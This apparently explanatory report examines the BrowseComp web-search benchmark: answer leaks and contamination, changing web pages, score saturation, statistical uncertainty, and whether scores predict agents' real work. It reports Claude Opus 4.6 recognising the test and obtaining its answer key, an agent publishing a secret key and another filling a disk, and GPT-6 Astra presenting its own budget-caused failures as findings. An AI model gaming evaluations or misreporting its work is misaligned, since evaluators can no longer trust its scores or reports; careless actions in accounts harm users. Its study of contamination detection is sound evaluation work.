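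The correction also changes a ranking in the researchers' favour, moving their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, ahead of Agents-A1. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% with up to four fresh starts allowed when a run reached its turn limit without an answer. On first attempts, it scored 54.5%.

Their case studies show agents finding dataset records with the answer filled in, logs of earlier evaluations, other agents' published runs, research papers that print a question with its answer, and a public discussion of a disputed reference answer. Each case shows that an agent encountered such material, but not whether the material affected the result. In one case the agent had already found the answer in independent sources, and in another the judge marked the agent's final answer wrong.

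Anthropic found a smaller effect when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 with an improved method of detecting unintended solutions. In the run with several agents, the method flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 again. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell by only 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. If they had failed all 11, it would have fallen by only 0.87 points. In the best single-agent run, the new method flagged three problems that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without running them again, which lowered that score by 0.24 points.

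In two cases, the model recognised the test and obtained its answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) classifies this behaviour as a hazard because it could lead to harm but had not yet done so.

The audit suggests that the problem is small, but it counts only the cases its detection method catches. It also leaves out anything the model learned about the questions in training, which could affect far more than 11 questions.

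### How does the live web change between tests?

BrowseComp mostly asks about settled facts, but the web pages that record them can disappear. If the university in the harbour-ice example took its old thesis catalogue offline, the question would become harder or even impossible to answer, although the reference answer would still be right. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a test of using websites, expired within a year, though this isn't an estimate for BrowseComp.

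Agents can also lose access to pages that still exist. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that sites use CAPTCHAs and other measures to block automated visitors, and that these measures will probably become more restrictive. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites a study in which failures were often caused by blocked or slow-loading pages rather than weaknesses in the model. If an agent's score changes over several months, part of the change may therefore be due to changes in the web rather than in the agent.

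Each round of BrowseComp testing can add traces of agents' searches to the web. Anthropic found that some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page from each search they receive. If an agent searches one of these sites using part of a BrowseComp question, a search engine may index the resulting page, and later agents may find it. The page can show how the earlier agent broke the question down or which candidates it considered, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

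### What would fix this?

Blocklists are the easiest remedy to add because they leave the rest of the test unchanged. The software refuses to open pages known to carry test material and removes them from search results. Choosing what to list is difficult because nobody can easily predict which shopping site will turn an agent's query into a page, and a rule that blocks whole code repositories may also remove legitimate evidence.

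Reviewing the agents' records afterwards catches some of what a blocklist misses. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had a model review every transcript, and checked the flagged cases by hand. A later version of its method still found three more cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' detector for explicit answers caught 83.3% of the cases that people had identified in one medical dataset. Outsiders could do their own checks if developers published the search provider, time, queries and ranked results, which *VistaHop* (2026), a test of search with images, recommends recording.

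A fixed corpus solves more of the problem, because pages can't vanish, new traces can't appear, and the people who build the corpus can screen it for test material. But models can still answer from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, they scored between 19.7% and 44.5% closed-book.

Fresh questions make it harder for agents to answer from memory, at least for a while, but writing them is expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. One agent gathers recent facts and writes a question, another filters out unreliable or overly familiar facts, and a third looks for shortcuts to the answer. The benchmark has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, all with answers that depend on information from 2026. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 46.2% of the English questions. Without tools, it still answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese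 ones, so using recent answers reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it.

Automation also has drawbacks. Human reviewers checked 400 of the questions and found faults in 12.2% of them. Building the set took roughly 40,000 hours of processor time, and *EvoBrowseComp* plans to renew it only once a year. The limit of 40 tool calls per question also affected the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 16.5% in English, behind the older DeepSeek-V3.2 at 23.0%, and *EvoBrowseComp* reports that many of the newer model family's runs exceeded the limit.

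New questions also become less useful once they are public, because they can enter training data or turn up in searches. Replacing them makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. The strongest design would combine new questions with a frozen copy of the web pages needed to answer them, so that every agent tested that year searched the same material. For BrowseComp as it stands, developers could at least publish a closed-book score beside the usual one, using the same number of tries for both.

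## What do scores near the ceiling say about autonomous agents?

The best scores now leave little room for improvement, whatever share of them comes from memory. The top score rose from 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research in April 2025 to 86.6% for a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents in February 2026 and 93.3% for a group of Claude Mythos 5 agents in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched by the Chinese company Moonshot in October 2026, has a reported score of 92.1%. That is higher than Mythos 5's score working alone (88.0%) if a single agent earned it, but slightly below the best Mythos 5 group's score if a group did.

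A test is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. BrowseComp is nearly saturated for the strongest systems but not for weaker ones. The BrowseComp scores of the 11 models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study still spanned 26 points.

Evaluators and developers now emphasize other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. BrowseComp isn't in the index or in the company's lists of additional and legacy tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on web search. Kimi's launch post opens with coding, where K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. These choices show what companies want to advertise, and the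 companies may still run BrowseComp.

### How big does a gap have to be?

If we treat the 1,266 questions as a sample of all the similar questions that trainers might have written, a score p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/1,266)

At a score of 92%, the standard error is about 0.76 percentage points, so a score of 92.1% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 90.6% to 93.6%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.07 points, so a gap would have to exceed 2.1 points, or about 27 questions, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

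This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because both systems answer the same questions. Even so, a gap of five questions, such as 92.1% against 92.5%, is too small to rank two systems. The evidence for the higher scorer is strongest if the two systems differ on only five questions and it gets all five right. Two equally good systems would still produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), and the evidence gets weaker if they differ on more questions.

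Faulty reference answers add a different kind of uncertainty. A system that scores 92.1% misses 100 questions. If 5% of the questions were faulty, as in the sample that Zhao and colleagues checked, that would be about 63 questions. If half of those led to a correct answer being marked wrong, they would account for about 32 of the 100 misses, and a flawless agent would score 97.5%. A score well above the practical ceiling would be a reason to suspect that the agent had seen the answer key.

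An unknown ceiling also makes the trend hard to extrapolate. The best score rose by about 3 points a month between April 2025 and June 2026, and a straight line at that rate would pass 100% within three months. A common remedy is to use log-odds, ln(p/(c − p)), where c is the ceiling, because this scale has no upper limit. Between Deep Research's 51.5% and Mythos 5's 93.3%, the log-odds rose by 2.57 if the ceiling is 100% and by 3.84 if it is 95%. The estimate of progress is therefore about 50% larger if one question in 20 is impossible to get right.

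Differences in scaffolds can affect scores more than any of this. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the same model scored 62.7% on a test of interactive puzzles with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. BrowseComp has no standard scaffold, and the token budget and search engine also affect the score. Two published scores may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the models.

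### What would a forecast have to assume?

Someone who takes high BrowseComp scores as a sign that capable autonomous agents are near has to accept three claims:

1. The score measures how well an agent searches.
2. Poor searching is what limits autonomous agents.
3. The upward trend will carry over to other kinds of work.

Few, if any, prominent forecasts rest on this argument from BrowseComp. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, bases her predictions on the length of software task that a model can complete, as measured by METR, the evaluation nonprofit where she works. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, looks for trends in four measures, including the group's Epoch Capabilities Index, and asks for more tests outside programming and mathematics. Even Naam's (2026) critique of such forecasts, *The Most Important Charts in AI are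 Wrong*, addresses extrapolations from METR's measure and Epoch's index. Readers are more likely to make the BrowseComp argument themselves when they see a chart of rising scores.

The claim about searching is fairly well supported. Memory can't explain all of the rise in scores, because agents also found many of the recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp*, which models almost never got right without search. Bigger token budgets can't explain all of it either, since Opus 4.6 clearly beat Opus 4.5 at equal token use. Agents have become much better at finding obscure facts, and their BrowseComp scores reflect that progress.

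A low score is useful too, because memory, leaked answers, lenient marking and large budgets all push scores up. An agent that scores 40% with all these advantages is probably a weak searcher. That conclusion doesn't hold if the agent had a poor search engine or a small budget, so both are worth checking.

### Is searching what holds agents back?

Testing the second claim requires tasks in which agents have to do more than find something. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer with ordinary applications and simulated websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the rules, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank records, recover the employee's details from an earlier claim, and revise its work when a new email arrives.

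Two models with almost identical BrowseComp scores did much worse here.

| Model | BrowseComp | OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% (one agent) | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A BrowseComp answer has one item to check, while OSWorld tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. The partial scores show that the agents often completed much of a task. With only 108 tasks, the gap between the two models is also uncertain, at about 1.5 standard errors. Neither point comes close to explaining why a model that answers 84% of BrowseComp questions fails to complete four-fifths of these tasks.

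Still, the two scores alone can't show whether searching is the main obstacle. Suppose each task required one search, which succeeded 84.3% of the time, and then everything else had to go right. To complete 20.6% of tasks, Opus 4.8 would have to get the rest right 24% of the time, so perfect searching would raise its completion rate only to 24%. But if each task required ten such searches, all ten would succeed only 18% of the time (0.843¹⁰), and searching would be the main obstacle.

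The records of the agents' runs are more informative. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of stated requirements, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some of these failures resemble poor searching, because the agent has to find a detail such as an employee number. But it first has to notice that it needs the detail, whereas a BrowseComp question states exactly what to look for.

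GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. It and the slightly older Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

BrowseComp also doesn't measure the damage that an agent's mistakes can do. A search agent that opens the wrong page loses some time and tokens, but an agent working in someone's accounts can do damage even while it makes progress on the task. In one OSWorld run, an agent published a code repository without noticing that it contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that about 398 megabytes of disk space were left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

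### Does progress carry over to other work?

The low OSWorld scores have since risen. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had completed 44.3% of the tasks on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, more than twice Opus 4.8's share in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a figure of 72.6% for a later model, but this appears to be a partial score, and the comparable figure for Opus 5 is 77.7%. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page tracks full completion, which is the better guide to whether an agent can finish a job without help.

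So the third claim is partly right. Models that improve at searching tend to improve at other things, probably because the same advances in training help with both. But it was impossible to tell from a BrowseComp score of 84% whether a model would complete 13% or 44% of these tasks, or when the improvement would come.

Work without a fixed answer is harder still. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests built from professional tasks and concluded that high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole jobs, because the tasks were too well defined and self-contained. BrowseComp questions are more self-contained than the tasks in any of those tests.

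Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a set of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

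*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard for employees. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Since a model can lead a broad index of capabilities without meeting that standard, leading a narrower test of web search doesn't show that it can do this work.

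Epoch's test also has limits. It covers a few tasks at one organisation, and Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the results then understate how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

### What would be a better basis for a forecast?

METR's time horizon is better suited to forecasting. METR records or estimates how long skilled people take on each task, then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100, a time horizon can keep growing as long as evaluators can supply longer tasks.

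In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year if that rate continued.

But supplying longer tasks is difficult. In March 2026, Cotra noted that METR's earlier set was nearly saturated. The time horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. How long people take on the tasks is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could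 then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

Time horizons also may not carry over from one kind of task to another. METR based its original trend only on software and research tasks, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) set out to address. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software, yet months later no model in OSWorld's analysis of task length completed more than 10% of the computer tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes.

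Naam reports an even larger gap after converting models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons and comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion adds error, so these ratios are rough, but they are too large to dismiss as noise.

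One likely reason for such gaps is that developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some work of that kind. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. BrowseComp's answers are easy to check by design, so questions like these are well suited to training. Its scores have therefore probably risen faster than agents' ability to do work that depends on judgement.
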